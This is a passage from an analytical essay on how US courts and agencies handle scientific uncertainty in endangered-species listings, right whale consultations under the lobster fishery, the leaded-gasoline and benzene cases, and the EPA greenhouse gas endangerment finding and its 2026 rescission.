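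The ruling sent the proposal back to the Service without ordering a listing, and the Service withdrew it again in October 2020. Conservation groups sued again, stating in their complaint (Earthjustice, 2020) that the Service had lost or settled every earlier court challenge to its wolverine decisions. Another Montana judge set aside the second withdrawal in May 2022, and in November 2023 the Service listed the wolverine as threatened, mainly because of climate change. That was more than ten years after the proposal and 29 years after the first petition. The wolverine went without the Act's protection throughout, and losing in court had few consequences for the Service.

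### The walrus and an unexplained reversal

Pacific walruses dive for clams on the shallow sea floor and rest on floating ice between dives. When the summer ice retreats over deep water, they crowd onto beaches instead, where stampedes can crush the calves. In February 2011 the Fish and Wildlife Service found that listing the walrus was warranted but precluded. In its 45-page decision, the Service examined each cause of danger named in the statute and looked ahead to 2100.

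In a three-page decision in October 2017, the Service concluded that the walrus did not qualify for listing after all. It shortened the foreseeable future to 2060, reasoning that any forecast of how walruses would respond after that date would be speculation. It also said that walruses had adapted to the loss of ice better than it had expected in 2011.

Either reason might have justified refusing to list the walrus. A federal judge in Alaska upheld the decision, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Haaland* (2021). The government argued that a longer scientific assessment accompanying the decision supplied the reasoning. The court answered that the assessment contained some new information, but that the Fish and Wildlife Service had never explained why this information overturned its 2011 findings. The Service also had not explained why it shortened its horizon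 for the walrus, whereas the Fisheries Service had explained why it lengthened its horizon for the bearded seal. The Supreme Court has required a fuller explanation when an agency's new view contradicts its earlier factual findings.

The court sent the matter back without holding that 2060 was too soon or that the walrus was threatened. A longer explanation of the same conclusion might well have survived review.

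### The ribbon seal and an explained refusal

The Fisheries Service had already won a case of this kind over the ribbon seal, which lives in the Bering Sea and Russia's Sea of Okhotsk and breeds on the spring ice. The agency refused to list the seal in December 2008, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California upheld the refusal in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Lubchenco* (2010).

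A team of eight scientists had estimated that there were probably at least 200,000 ribbon seals, though nobody had a reliable count or knew the trend. The team distinguished the summer ice of the Arctic Ocean, which was shrinking fast, from the winter and spring ice farther south, which would keep forming every winter because of the cold and darkness. Its models showed that the Bering Sea would almost certainly have ice in April up to 2050, but would more often have little ice in May and June. The agency therefore expected the seals to decline gradually, but not enough to put them in danger of extinction.

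The agency looked no further than 2050, as the Fish and Wildlife Service had done for the polar bear, because the climate models diverged after that. The Center for Biological Diversity and Greenpeace replied that every scenario showed further warming after 2050, so the seals' habitat would keep shrinking even if nobody could say how fast. They also argued that protection would come too late if the agency waited, because past emissions had already committed the world to more warming.

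Magistrate Judge Elizabeth Laporte accepted much of this. She rejected the agency's claim that many models allowed for cooling after 2050, and wrote that the agency could reasonably have concluded that warming would continue to 2100. She upheld the refusal anyway, because the uncertainty grew with time and the agency had looked at the later projections before setting them aside. She applied the same reasoning to ocean acidification, although the agency's own report placed its main effects after 2050. The agency had also put the seal on a list of "species of concern", which gives no protection but commits the agency to further study. It reviewed the seal in 2013 and again declined to list it.

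The Fisheries Service won in court both when it looked ahead to 2050 and refused to list the ribbon seal, and when it looked ahead to 2095 and listed the bearded seal. The choice of horizon can decide whether a species qualifies, yet judges will accept quite different horizons if the agency gives reasons for them.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

The decisions not to list the wolverine and the ribbon seal both cited uncertainty about climate change. For the seal, the Fisheries Service applied the best ice models it had to the months when the seals need ice, and reached the conclusion its scientists recommended. For the wolverine, the Fish and Wildlife Service rejected the best study it had, against the advice of its staff and most of its reviewers, and did not replace it with anything comparable. An agency rarely wins in court when its own experts have contradicted its reasons in writing.

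Some lawyers read the Act as going further and resolving doubt in favour of the species. Horan argues that any shortage of data should count in favour of listing. The plaintiffs in the ribbon seal case made a similar argument, and Laporte answered by quoting a 2007 Oregon decision. Under its reasoning, agencies that had to give species the benefit of the doubt would have to list any species that might become endangered, which would mean nearly all of them.

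In 2014 the Fish and Wildlife Service refused to list the Arctic grayling, a cold-water relative of the trout that survives in a few Montana rivers, partly because the agency could not tell how the fish would respond to warming. The Ninth Circuit held in 2018 that this uncertainty did not excuse the Service from considering the effects of warming. *Can the Precautionary Principle Save the Endangered Species Act* (Geiling, 2020) concludes that the courts now read a weak form of the precautionary principle into the Act, under which a lack of certainty cannot by itself justify doing nothing.

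The cases support that weak form, not Horan's stronger one. An agency cannot refuse to list a species merely because the evidence is uncertain, since the same uncertainty could equally support listing. It has to explain why the uncertainty counts against listing in the particular case. If it does, judges will usually accept its answer, even when they might have decided differently. This rule helps a species only when the agency has been careless or evasive, and it is not a precautionary presumption.

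### Relying on promises to protect the lizard

The dunes sagebrush lizard burrows in sand beneath low oak shrubs in south-eastern New Mexico and west Texas, within the Permian Basin, the largest oil-producing region in the United States. The Fish and Wildlife Service proposed listing it as endangered in December 2010, mainly because oil and gas development and the spraying of the shrubs with herbicide were destroying its habitat. In June 2012 the Service withdrew the proposal. It accepted that the danger was real but predicted that new conservation agreements would reduce it enough that listing was unnecessary.

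In New Mexico, oil companies and ranchers had signed agreements that supplemented protections on federal land. Texas had a plan, only a few months old and run by the state comptroller's office, under which landowners and companies could volunteer to avoid the lizard's habitat or make up for damage to it. In return, they received an assurance that a later listing would bring them no extra restrictions.

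The Act requires agencies to consider states' efforts to protect a species, but the goshawk case had shown the problem with relying on measures that nobody has yet taken. In 2003 the two wildlife agencies adopted a policy for judging such measures. An agency may count a new effort only if it is sufficiently certain that people will carry it out and that it will work. Nine criteria cover implementation, including whether the parties have the money, staff and legal authority, and whether enough volunteers will join. Six cover effectiveness, including whether the plan addresses the threats to the species, sets measurable targets with dates, and provides for monitoring and for changes if it fails.

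Conservation groups challenged the withdrawal in another case called *Defenders of Wildlife v. Jewell*. They argued that the Texas plan could not meet these criteria because joining was voluntary and state law kept each participant's commitments confidential. A trial judge ruled for the Service in 2014. According to Horan, the judge reasoned that the Service had new information on how a management plan was working, had evaluated state plans covering the vast majority of the habitat, and had consulted experts. The D.C. Circuit affirmed in March 2016, a month before the Montana ruling on the wolverine. It held that the Service had applied its own policy reasonably because most of the habitat was already enrolled, the Texas plan limited further losses, and the Service would receive regular reports.

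The Service accepted the Texas plan for the lizard on a forecast that landowners and oil companies would keep their promises, though the plan had almost no record. It later asked for more proof about snow in the wolverine case, and the science could not meet that standard. The two court rulings were still consistent, because the Service had put the Texas plan through a published test and had dismissed the snow study without one.

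The plan lasted about six years. It had been designed for oil and gas drilling, but mining companies began digging up the dunes on a large scale for fracking sand. Texas gave up the plan in 2018, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Aims to Keep Dunes Sagebrush Lizards Protected in Texas, New Mexico* (2026). The Center, which opposed the plan from the start, calls it non-binding. The New Mexico agreements continued, but by 2023 the Service considered the lizard functionally extinct in 47 per cent of its range. The failure in Texas shows a gap in the policy, which tests whether the people who sign a plan will keep to it but can do little about an industry that arrives later. The failure does not prove that the 2012 decision was unlawful, because a court judges a decision on the evidence available at the time.

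### The listing of 2024 and its removal

The Center petitioned again in 2018 and sued over the delay in 2022. In May 2024 the Service listed the lizard as endangered after concluding that oil and gas development had made the loss of its habitat "effectively permanent". Texas sued that September, and its attorney general, Ken Paxton, argued that the Service had not used the best scientific and commercial data (Runnels, 2026, *Texas lizard's U.S. endangered status ends amid Paxton lawsuit*).

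The government never defended the listing in a full hearing. In June 2026 it told the court that the Service had made a "serious and fundamental" error by assuming that nobody could restore the habitat, and by discounting experimental restoration that "showed promise" (Stempel, 2026, *U.S. revokes endangered species listing for Permian Basin lizard*). The settlement requires the Service to review the lizard's status and decide within two years whether to list it again. Judge David Counts approved the settlement on 21 July, and the lizard has no protection under the Act during the review (Stevenson, 2026, *Judge approves agreement to remove ESA protections for Texas lizard*).

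The Service may have been wrong to treat the damage as permanent. But a promising experiment is weak evidence that restoration will work across the lizard's range, and the Service's own policy requires an effort to be reasonably certain to succeed before it can count against a listing. In its filing, the government said only that the assessment was incomplete and potentially inaccurate. It did not find that the lizard is safe. Ordinarily, the Service must publish a proposal, take comments and justify its conclusion on the best available data before it can delist a species. The settlement removed the listing before the Service had resolved the scientific question.

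In the walrus case, conservation groups could force the Service to explain its reversal because they had brought the lawsuit. Here both parties to the lawsuit wanted the listing removed. The Center had tried to join the case in March 2025 to defend the listing, but the court refused, reasoning that the government would do so. The Center appealed that refusal, and on 14 August 2026 it also appealed the settlement.

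A similar dispute suggests that it has a chance. The same Texas court struck down the listing of the lesser prairie-chicken, a grassland bird, at the government's request. Law360's *5th Circ. Says Enviro Groups Timely In Prairie-Chicken Fight* reports that the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, let two environmental groups join that lawsuit because they had reapplied once the government made clear that it would stop defending the listing. Unless the appeals court restores the lizard's listing, the Service has until about July 2028 to decide whether it qualifies, and the Act does not prevent companies from clearing the lizard's dunes in the meantime.

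## The right whale and the lobster fishery: a court rejects worst-case assumptions

A federal agency that licenses an activity must ensure that the activity is "not likely to jeopardize" any listed species. The wildlife agencies that advise on such licences used to resolve uncertain evidence in favour of the species. In June 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled that they may not, in a dispute over whether the American lobster fishery jeopardises the North Atlantic right whale.

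The right whale has been on the endangered list since 1970. Its numbers recovered slowly to nearly 500 in 2011, then fell to an estimated 368 by 2019. Ships and fishing gear cause most of the deaths. Ropes run from lobster traps on the sea floor to buoys at the surface, and a whale that swims into one may thrash, wrap itself in the line and drown, or drag the gear for months. After the Gulf of Maine warmed abruptly in 2010, the whales' food became scarce there, and many moved in summer to Canada's Gulf of St Lawrence, where snow crab boats use heavier gear. In 2017, ships and gear killed 17 right whales, 12 found in Canada and five in the United States.

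The National Marine Fisheries Service licenses the lobster fishery in federal waters and is also the government's expert on whales. One of its divisions therefore had to consult another to determine whether the fishery would appreciably reduce the right whale's chances of surviving and recovering.

### From two deaths to 46 a decade

In its *Endangered Species Act Section 7 Consultation Biological Opinion* (2021), the National Marine Fisheries Service counted serious injuries as deaths and some poorly documented cases as a fraction of a death. By this count, entanglement killed 48.5 right whales between 2010 and 2018. Investigators traced two of these deaths to US gear and 7.75 to Canadian gear. They could not trace the other 38.75, because whales often shed the rope and most rope has no marks showing its origin. The agency then estimated how many more deaths US gear had caused.

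| Deaths in 2010–2018 | Assumption | Deaths added to the US total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 traced to US gear | None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 38.75 from entanglement, country unknown | Half involved US gear | 19.4 | 21.4 |
| 1 in the United States, cause unknown | 77 per cent chance of entanglement | 0.8 | 22.1 |
| 12 with country and cause unknown | Half in the United States, 77 per cent of those from entanglement | 4.6 | 26.8 |
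| 110.5 that nobody saw | Same as the row above | 42.5 | 69.3 |

The total comes to 7.7 deaths a year. The agency subtracted a small number for gillnets, which are walls of fishing net, and attributed the rest to traps. It then assigned 60.4 per cent of the trap deaths to federal waters, because that was their share of the risk in a model of where whales and ropes overlap. This left 4.57 deaths a year, or about 46 a decade.

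Unseen deaths added the most to the agency's estimate. A statistical model that follows individual whales through repeated sightings estimated 190 total deaths over the nine years, of which only about 80 had been documented. The agency assumed that humans had caused all the undocumented deaths. The lobstermen objected that whales also die naturally, but the agency cited research finding that humans cause nearly all deaths of right whales older than calves.

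The even split between the two countries was harder to defend, since almost four times as many deaths had been traced to Canada as to the United States. The agency usually divides untraced deaths according to the time whales spend in each country's waters. It thought this method would probably have assigned more than half to the United States, but the whales had moved and nobody had surveyed their whole range. It also noted the large number of ropes in US waters. Outside reviewers called the even split reasonable but disagreed on whether it was accurate. The agency used the same split in *Taking of Marine Mammals Incidental to Commercial Fishing Operations* (2021), published in the Federal Register, to set a goal of cutting deaths by 60 per cent.

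If the agency had divided the untraced and unseen deaths in the same ratio as the traced ones, it would have estimated about 20 deaths a decade. If it had kept the even split but left out the unseen deaths, it would have estimated about 17. Both changes together give about eight, or 0.8 a year. The agency had calculated that right whales could sustain 0.8 deaths a year from all human causes combined, including ships and Canadian gear. The fishery therefore looked like a serious problem even on assumptions much more favorable to it.

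The agency did not always choose the most pessimistic figure. It based the 77 per cent on deaths with a known cause, although entanglement accounted for 87 per cent of the whales that had vanished after a life-threatening injury. It assigned unidentified gear to traps because 99.7 per cent of the vertical ropes in the area belonged to traps. But it said at the start of its analysis that it would "generally select" the value implying higher risk where the data allowed a range. It also used worst-case figures to project the whale population over 50 years, and admitted that the results "very likely" overstated the chance of decline.

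### A favourable finding with a price

The agency expected federal fisheries to go on killing 2.69 whales a year even after a first round of new gear rules. It still did not find that the fishery jeopardised the whale, because it had defined the licensed activity to include the Conservation Framework, a plan to cut the deaths to 0.136 a year by 2030. The fishery could stay open only if the cuts went ahead. The first round required weaker ropes, more traps on each line and a seasonal ban on buoy lines in part of the Gulf of Maine. The agency expected these rules to cost lobstermen $50 million to $90 million over six years.

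Conservation groups and lobstermen both sued. In July 2022 Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the conservation groups, partly because the new gear rules would not reduce whale deaths as quickly as the Marine Mammal Protection Act required. Two months later, in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2022), he ruled against the lobstermen. He found that the agency had favoured the whale only where the best data left several reasonable answers. The Endangered Species Act allowed this policy but did not require it, he held, and the agency could drop it at any time.

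### The D.C. Circuit's reasons

The appeals court reversed that second ruling on 16 June 2023. Writing for a unanimous panel in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, Ginsburg (2023) started from the word "likely", which Congress added to the consultation section in 1979. Until then, the section had simply told agencies not to jeopardise a species, and in 1978 the Supreme Court had read that absolute wording to stop a nearly finished dam to protect the snail darter, a small fish. Ginsburg gave "likely" its ordinary meaning of more likely than not, which the Ninth Circuit had accepted in the bearded seal case.

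He then wrote that an agency must use the best data available, "not the most pessimistic", and may not presume that missing data would have counted against the fishery. This is the court's best argument, because pessimistic choices compound when an agency multiplies them. Suppose an estimate is the product of four independent quantities, and the agency picks a value for each that has a one-in-five chance of being too low. The chance that all four true values exceed the agency's values is one in 625. Such an estimate might be useful for planning, but it doesn't describe what is likely.

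Ginsburg also reasoned that when Congress wants agencies to take precautions, it says so in the statute. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires regulators to leave "an adequate margin of safety" when they set air quality standards. The consultation section has no such language, and he would not read it as giving agencies the power to block any activity whose effects are uncertain.

Ginsburg also argued that there are worst cases on every side. New gear might fail, the fishery might have to close for good, and thousands of people might lose their jobs and then their health. A presumption in favour of one protected species might also harm another that eats it or competes with it. The point about other species is sound, but the point about jobs fits this statute less well, because the Act does not let the wildlife agency weigh lost jobs against jeopardy. Congress left that to a committee of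 senior officials who can grant exemptions. Ginsburg stressed that a scientific adviser has no business choosing "whales over people", and the same logic rules out favouring people.

Ginsburg refused to defer to the agency's reading of the Act because the agency had been inconsistent. In 2019 it agreed that nothing in the Act required worst-case assumptions. In 2021 it told the public that Congress required it to favour the whale, and it never acknowledged the change. In court it argued instead that the Act was silent and left the choice to the agency. A year after Ginsburg's ruling, *Loper Bright* ended that kind of deference altogether.

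The court left open whether the estimate of 46 deaths a decade was wrong. Ginsburg thought the even split had "little empirical support" but said it might still be rational enough to survive review. He could not tell what the agency would have assumed without its general policy, and a court may uphold a decision only for the reasons the agency gave. If the agency defended each assumption as its best estimate, it could publish much the same number again.

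### Effects that nobody can estimate

Sometimes an agency cannot attach even a rough probability to an outcome. Ginsburg called this "brute uncertainty", and cited the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that nobody can measure. Ginsburg expected such cases to be rare, because an agency can usually make a defensible estimate and courts will defer to it. In those cases he relied on the agencies' own regulations, under which an effect counts only if it is "reasonably certain to occur", based on "clear and substantial information". If the agency cannot make a reasoned prediction, he concluded, "the effect must be disregarded".

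In practice, this sets the unknown effect to zero, which is the assumption most favourable to the fishery. Ginsburg said the adviser should grant the licence unless it can reject the "null hypothesis" of no jeopardy. But the Act requires the licensing agency to ensure that jeopardy is *not* likely, and an agency that has no idea how likely jeopardy is has not ensured that. The court's reading is workable, but the text does not clearly require resolving uncertainty against the species.

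The rule also gives an industry little reason to find out what harm it does, since an effect that nobody can estimate is not counted. The gear rules addressed part of this problem by requiring lobstermen to mark their ropes.

The regulations behind the rule have since changed. The agencies removed the requirement for "clear and substantial information" in 2024, and the California ruling of March 2026 struck down the "reasonably certain" limit. That ruling does not bind the D.C. Circuit, but if it is upheld on appeal and other courts follow it, an agency facing brute uncertainty will need another reason to ignore an effect.

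### The 1979 report and the critics

The agency had taken its policy from a report by the House and Senate negotiators who settled the 1979 wording. They wrote that the new language "continues to give the benefit of the doubt to the species" and that the licensing agency would still have to show its action was lawful. Ginsburg dismissed this as half a sentence of legislative history, which cannot create a duty missing from the statute.

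*Turning Tides* (Allan, 2024), a comment in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, quotes more of the report. The negotiators said the amendment brought the Act into line with existing agency practice and court decisions, and did not lessen agencies' obligations. They expected biological opinions to use the best evidence that "is available or can be developed" during the consultation, and expected an agency with inadequate information to make a reasonable effort to get more.

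This weakens the court's account of 1979. Ginsburg inferred from the change of wording that Congress wanted to lighten the burden on agencies, but the people who negotiated the wording denied it. A judge who reads only enacted text can still reach Ginsburg's result, but must draw that inference from the words alone. "Likely" is a less strict standard than an absolute ban, so the court is probably right about worst-case figures. The report is more useful against the rule on brute uncertainty, because it put the burden of proof on the licensing agency.

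Allan goes too far in predicting that agencies will struggle to defend predictive models. The same court had upheld the polar bear listing, which relied on climate models, and Ginsburg promised to defer to reasoned predictions. Allan also accuses the court of defying precedent, but the decisions she cites as precedent come from trial courts, whose rulings do not bind it.

### Consultation and listing

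The ruling interprets the section on consultation, so it does not directly govern listing, but much of its reasoning would carry over. The definition of a threatened species also uses "likely", the listing section also requires the best available data, and neither mentions precaution. The Fisheries Service chose its climate models for the bearded seal by checking them against past sea ice. If it had chosen a model because its predictions were the most pessimistic, the D.C. Circuit would now probably strike down the listing.

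Other parts of the court's reasoning would not carry over to listing decisions. In a listing, the wildlife agency makes the decision itself rather than only advising. It may not consider costs, so the argument about lost jobs would not apply. The regulations on "reasonably certain" effects apply only to consultation, so the order to disregard an effect that nobody can estimate has no obvious counterpart. For listings, the agency must still follow the D.C. Circuit's older instruction to decide on the available data even when they are inconclusive.

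In *The Endangered Species Act and the Precautionary Principle*, a short note for a law firm, Bosshardt expected litigants to invoke the decision in many administrative and judicial settings. In an early example, *Louisiana v. Haaland* (2023), the state and its allies challenged federal limits on oil leasing meant to protect Rice's whale in the Gulf of Mexico, citing the lobster ruling to argue that the government had unlawfully applied a precautionary principle. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeal because the conservation groups that brought it lacked standing, so it did not rule on that argument.

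### The whale rules since 2023

The D.C. Circuit cancelled the biological opinion for the lobster fishery and the related Jonah crab fishery, but left the first round of gear rules in force while the agency reconsidered them. Congress had already done more for the lobstermen than the court did. In December 2022, weeks after Boasberg ordered stricter rules by the end of 2024, Congress passed a spending law that declared the existing rules sufficient until 31 December 2028. Maine's congressional delegation secured that delay, which dismayed conservationists, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2023). The Fisheries Service then abandoned the Conservation Framework's timetable for the two fisheries. In January 2024, Boasberg vacated the orders that the conservation groups had won in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Raimondo*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

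The North Atlantic Right Whale Consortium, a network of researchers and conservation groups, estimated that 384 right whales were alive in 2024. The agency must have new rules in effect by the end of 2028 and needs a new biological opinion to support them. By then, investigators may be able to use the marks on lobster ropes to trace the kind of deaths that the agency could only split evenly between the United States and Canada in 2021, at least for whales still carrying rope when found.

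## Leaded gasoline and greenhouse gases: acting on what "may endanger"

When the D.C. Circuit barred worst-case assumptions about the right whale, it cited the Clean Air Act as a law in which Congress had asked for precaution. That Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict some pollutants because they "endanger" public health, before anyone has proved harm. The court had ruled in 1976, in a case about leaded gasoline, on how much evidence the EPA needs to do this.

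### The evidence against leaded gasoline

Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in 1923 because it raises the octane rating, which lets engines run more efficiently. By the early 1970s about 90 per cent of American gasoline contained lead, and the additives used more than 250,000 tons of lead a year. The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed EPA to control a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in large doses and that people absorb some of it from the air. There was disagreement about how much they absorb this way, since people also get lead from food, and some children get it from eating flakes of old paint.

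The D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) reviews EPA's evidence on lead in the air. Symptoms of lead poisoning usually appear at 80 or more micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and EPA thought it "prudent" to prevent levels above 40. To find out whether city air could bring someone to 40, EPA started from an experiment in which a volunteer reached that level by swallowing 600 micrograms of lead a day. The body absorbs about a tenth of that, or 60 micrograms, and an ordinary diet supplies up to 30 of the 60. A man who breathes 20 cubic metres of air a day and absorbs 30 per cent of the lead in it would get the other 30 from air containing 5 micrograms per cubic metre. Parts of several large cities had that much lead in their air.

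Two laboratory experiments that accounted for diet supported this calculation. Surveys also found that people living near busy roads had more lead in their blood than people living farther away. EPA also hypothesized that lead from exhaust settled in street dust and toddlers swallowed it. City dust contained a great deal of lead, and about half of children aged one to three eat things that are not food. But no study had traced the lead all the way from the exhaust pipe to a child.

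Other evidence favoured the industry. The Seven Cities Study, which EPA had helped to run, tested 1,935 adults and found at most three with a blood lead level of 40 or above. New Yorkers breathed more lead than Philadelphians but had less in their blood. Every federal department that EPA consulted criticised its first health assessment, and the health department saw no firm evidence that lead from gasoline harmed the general public. EPA rewrote the assessment twice. In late October 1973 the D.C. Circuit, ruling on an environmental group's lawsuit, gave the agency 30 days to decide whether to regulate. On 28 November EPA ordered refiners to cut lead in stages over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon.

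### Probability against severity

A three-judge panel struck down the rule, but the full court reheard the case and upheld it in March 1976 by five votes to four, in an opinion by Judge J. Skelly Wright. The lead companies had argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Wright replied that a hurricane can endanger a town and still miss it. He also noted that another section of the Act told EPA to list any air pollutant that "has an adverse effect" on health. He read that phrase as requiring proof of harm, because a listing forced every state to meet new air standards on a fixed timetable. Congress had used a different word for fuel additives, so he concluded that it wanted EPA to act earlier.

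Ethyl Corporation also argued, as a fallback, that the harm must at least be probable. Wright refused to require any fixed probability. He wrote that danger has two parts, "probability and severity", so a small chance of a grave harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a lesser one. He relied on *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), where another appeals court considered a company's dumping of asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. Workers who inhaled asbestos got cancer, but nobody had shown that swallowing it caused cancer too, and doctors found no fibres in the bodies of long-time residents. The court still ordered the company to stop within a reasonable time, because the harm it feared was cancer.

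Wright expressed this sliding scale almost mathematically, saying that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Taken literally, this means that the probability of a harm multiplied by its size must reach some constant. If a 10 per cent chance of 100 deaths is just enough, so is a 1 per cent chance of 1,000. The court never gave the constant a value. Doing so would have set the minimum probability that would justify regulating a harm of any given size. The court also limited the principle in a footnote. A catastrophic reactor accident, for instance, might be so improbable that an agency could give it little attention, and even a certain harm might be too trivial to justify national regulation.

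Wright stated the scale more broadly than he needed to. EPA had found a "significant" risk of severe harm, so the court did not have to decide whether a remote risk would be enough.

Wright said that the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where science could not yet supply it. EPA could reason from trends, theoretical projections and preliminary data, though not from "hunches or wild guesses". It did not need one decisive study, since many inconclusive studies that agree can support a conclusion that none of them supports alone. EPA could also count the lead in exhausts together with lead from other sources. Wright compared trying to measure the separate effect of exhaust lead to asking what harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone who has swallowed fourteen. He also wrote that the court might well have upheld a decision *not* to regulate on the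 same record. The word "endanger" allowed EPA to act on incomplete evidence but did not by itself require it to.

### The case for the dissent

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, writing for three of the four dissenters, thought the dispute over the legal standard was mostly semantic. He accepted that EPA could consider other sources of lead, but wanted the agency to show that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies and that this amount caused a significant hazard. Otherwise, he reasoned, removing it might achieve little. "All true risk assessment is based on facts and nothing else," he wrote. He thought the best evidence of future harm was harm already observed, either in 50 years of driving or in the laboratory.

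Wilkey also accused EPA of choosing its studies to fit its conclusion. EPA had discounted the Seven Cities Study for ignoring diet, then relied on surveys that also ignored diet, including comparisons between rich and poor parts of greater New York. He thought the majority had defended these choices with reasons EPA never gave. Several of the studies had reached EPA only weeks before the rule, too late for critics to answer them. The fourth dissenter, Judge George MacKinnon, agreed that the Act was precautionary but would have sent the rule back for better support.

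Wilkey's complaint about the choice of studies was strong. The majority answered that uncontrolled differences in diet are more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one. That holds for random differences, but rich and poor neighbourhoods differ systematically, in old paint as well as diet, and such differences can produce a false link. The laboratory experiments were better evidence, though they involved few people. Wilkey's demand for evidence of past harm was less reasonable, because traffic had emitted lead at the then-current rate for only 15 to 20 years, the whole population was breathing it, and researchers could not ethically poison volunteers to learn more.

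### What Congress changed and what the blood tests showed

Congress sided with the majority in 1977, rewriting the triggers in several sections of the Clean Air Act so that EPA could act on pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The House committee behind the change endorsed the *Ethyl* ruling. In the section on listing air pollutants, the new wording replaced "has an adverse effect", so a listing no longer required proof of actual harm. A court had already made EPA list lead after the Natural Resources Defense Council sued, and the agency set a national air standard for it in 1978.

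A national health survey soon supplied the evidence that EPA had lacked. Lee Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that Americans' average blood lead fell from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per 100 millilitres between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the decline in gasoline lead. James Pirkle and colleagues found in 1994 that the average had dropped by 78 per cent between the late 1970s and about 1990. The main cause of this longer decline was the reduction of lead in gasoline, though less lead in food cans also contributed. Wilkey had cited an EPA scientist's estimate that lead in the air explained only 3 per cent of the difference in blood lead between cities and suburbs.

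EPA's danger level of 40 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood turned out to be far too high, and since 2021 US health authorities have recommended follow-up for any child at or above 3.5. The health rule caused only part of the early decline, because most new cars from 1975 on had catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so they needed unleaded fuel.

The lead case shows how much harm a precautionary standard can prevent, but the outcome does not prove that the evidence was strong in 1973. The same approach had a different result at Lake Superior, where later studies found that the fibres in the water had no clear effect on cancer in Duluth.

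### One in a billion and one in a thousand

Four years after *Ethyl*, the Supreme Court was stricter with another health agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses, but the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million was "sketchy at best", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980). OSHA had reasoned that nobody knew a safe level for any carcinogen, so it should set the lowest limit that industry could achieve.

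In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), five U.S. Supreme Court justices struck down OSHA's new benzene limit without agreeing on a single opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that OSHA must find that workers face a "significant risk" at the existing limit before lowering it. He reasoned that the statute required safe workplaces, not risk-free ones.

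Stevens illustrated the idea with two sets of odds. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, he wrote, is plainly not significant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapour with 2 per cent benzene has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant. The first example is less clear than it looks, because its odds are for a single drink. About 225 million Americans drinking five glasses a day would have taken some 400 billion drinks a year, which at one death per billion means about 400 deaths. A threshold for individual risk ignores how many people are exposed, whereas *Ethyl*'s scale can count that number as part of the severity.

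Stevens allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions, if reputable scientists supported them, and to err on the side of protecting workers. The agency had to show that the risk was more likely than not significant. This is easier than showing that the harm itself is more likely than not, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of death can be significant even though a worker who faces it will almost certainly survive. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting for four, objected that workers would bear the risk of harms that medicine could not yet measure. OSHA later estimated 95 extra leukaemia deaths for every 1,000 workers exposed to 10 parts per million throughout their careers, and restored the lower limit in 1987.

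The two rulings are closer than their reputations suggest. EPA had found that lead posed a significant risk at existing levels of exposure, a finding OSHA had skipped for benzene. But *Ethyl* let EPA reach that finding by judgment from mixed evidence, while the benzene ruling pushed OSHA towards quantifying the risk, which an agency without data on low doses may be unable to do. The rulings differ partly because OSHA's statute had no word like "endanger".

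### From a refusal to a finding on greenhouse gases

The amended Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in the agency's judgment, contributes to pollution which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger health or welfare. In 2003 EPA denied a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. It argued that it lacked the authority, and that regulating would be unwise anyway while the science was uncertain and the president preferred other policies.

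The Supreme Court rejected both reasons in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), by five votes to four. Stevens, who again wrote the opinion, held that greenhouse gases fit the Act's broad definition of an air pollutant. EPA could decline to regulate them if it found that they did not contribute to climate change, or if it gave a reasonable explanation tied to the statute. Scientific uncertainty would excuse EPA only if it was so profound that the agency could not form a reasoned judgment. *Ethyl* had allowed EPA to regulate under uncertainty, and this decision came closer to requiring it, because EPA could no longer leave the question of endangerment unanswered for policy reasons.

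In December 2009, EPA found that six greenhouse gases, taken together, endanger public health and welfare by warming the climate. It separately found that American vehicles, which produce about 4.3 per cent of the world's emissions, contribute to the danger. EPA conceded that it would normally expect a larger share, but argued that no country would act on a global problem if each could excuse itself because its own contribution was small.

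Industry groups and several states challenged the findings, arguing among other things that EPA had not said what concentration of gases or what rise in temperature was dangerous. The D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the findings in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). It relied on *Ethyl* to hold that EPA needed no minimum threshold of risk or harm, and that the possible costs of regulating were irrelevant to the finding. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the ruling in 2013.

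### The grounds for the repeal

The finding obliged EPA to set vehicle standards, so a government that opposed the standards had a reason to attack the finding. The polar bear's listing put no limits on emissions, so no one had that reason to attack it. On 12 February 2026 EPA withdrew the finding and repealed all the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The proposed rule had included both scientific and legal grounds, but the final rule, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), dropped the scientific ones.

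| Ground | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Air pollution" means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure | Legal | Adopted |
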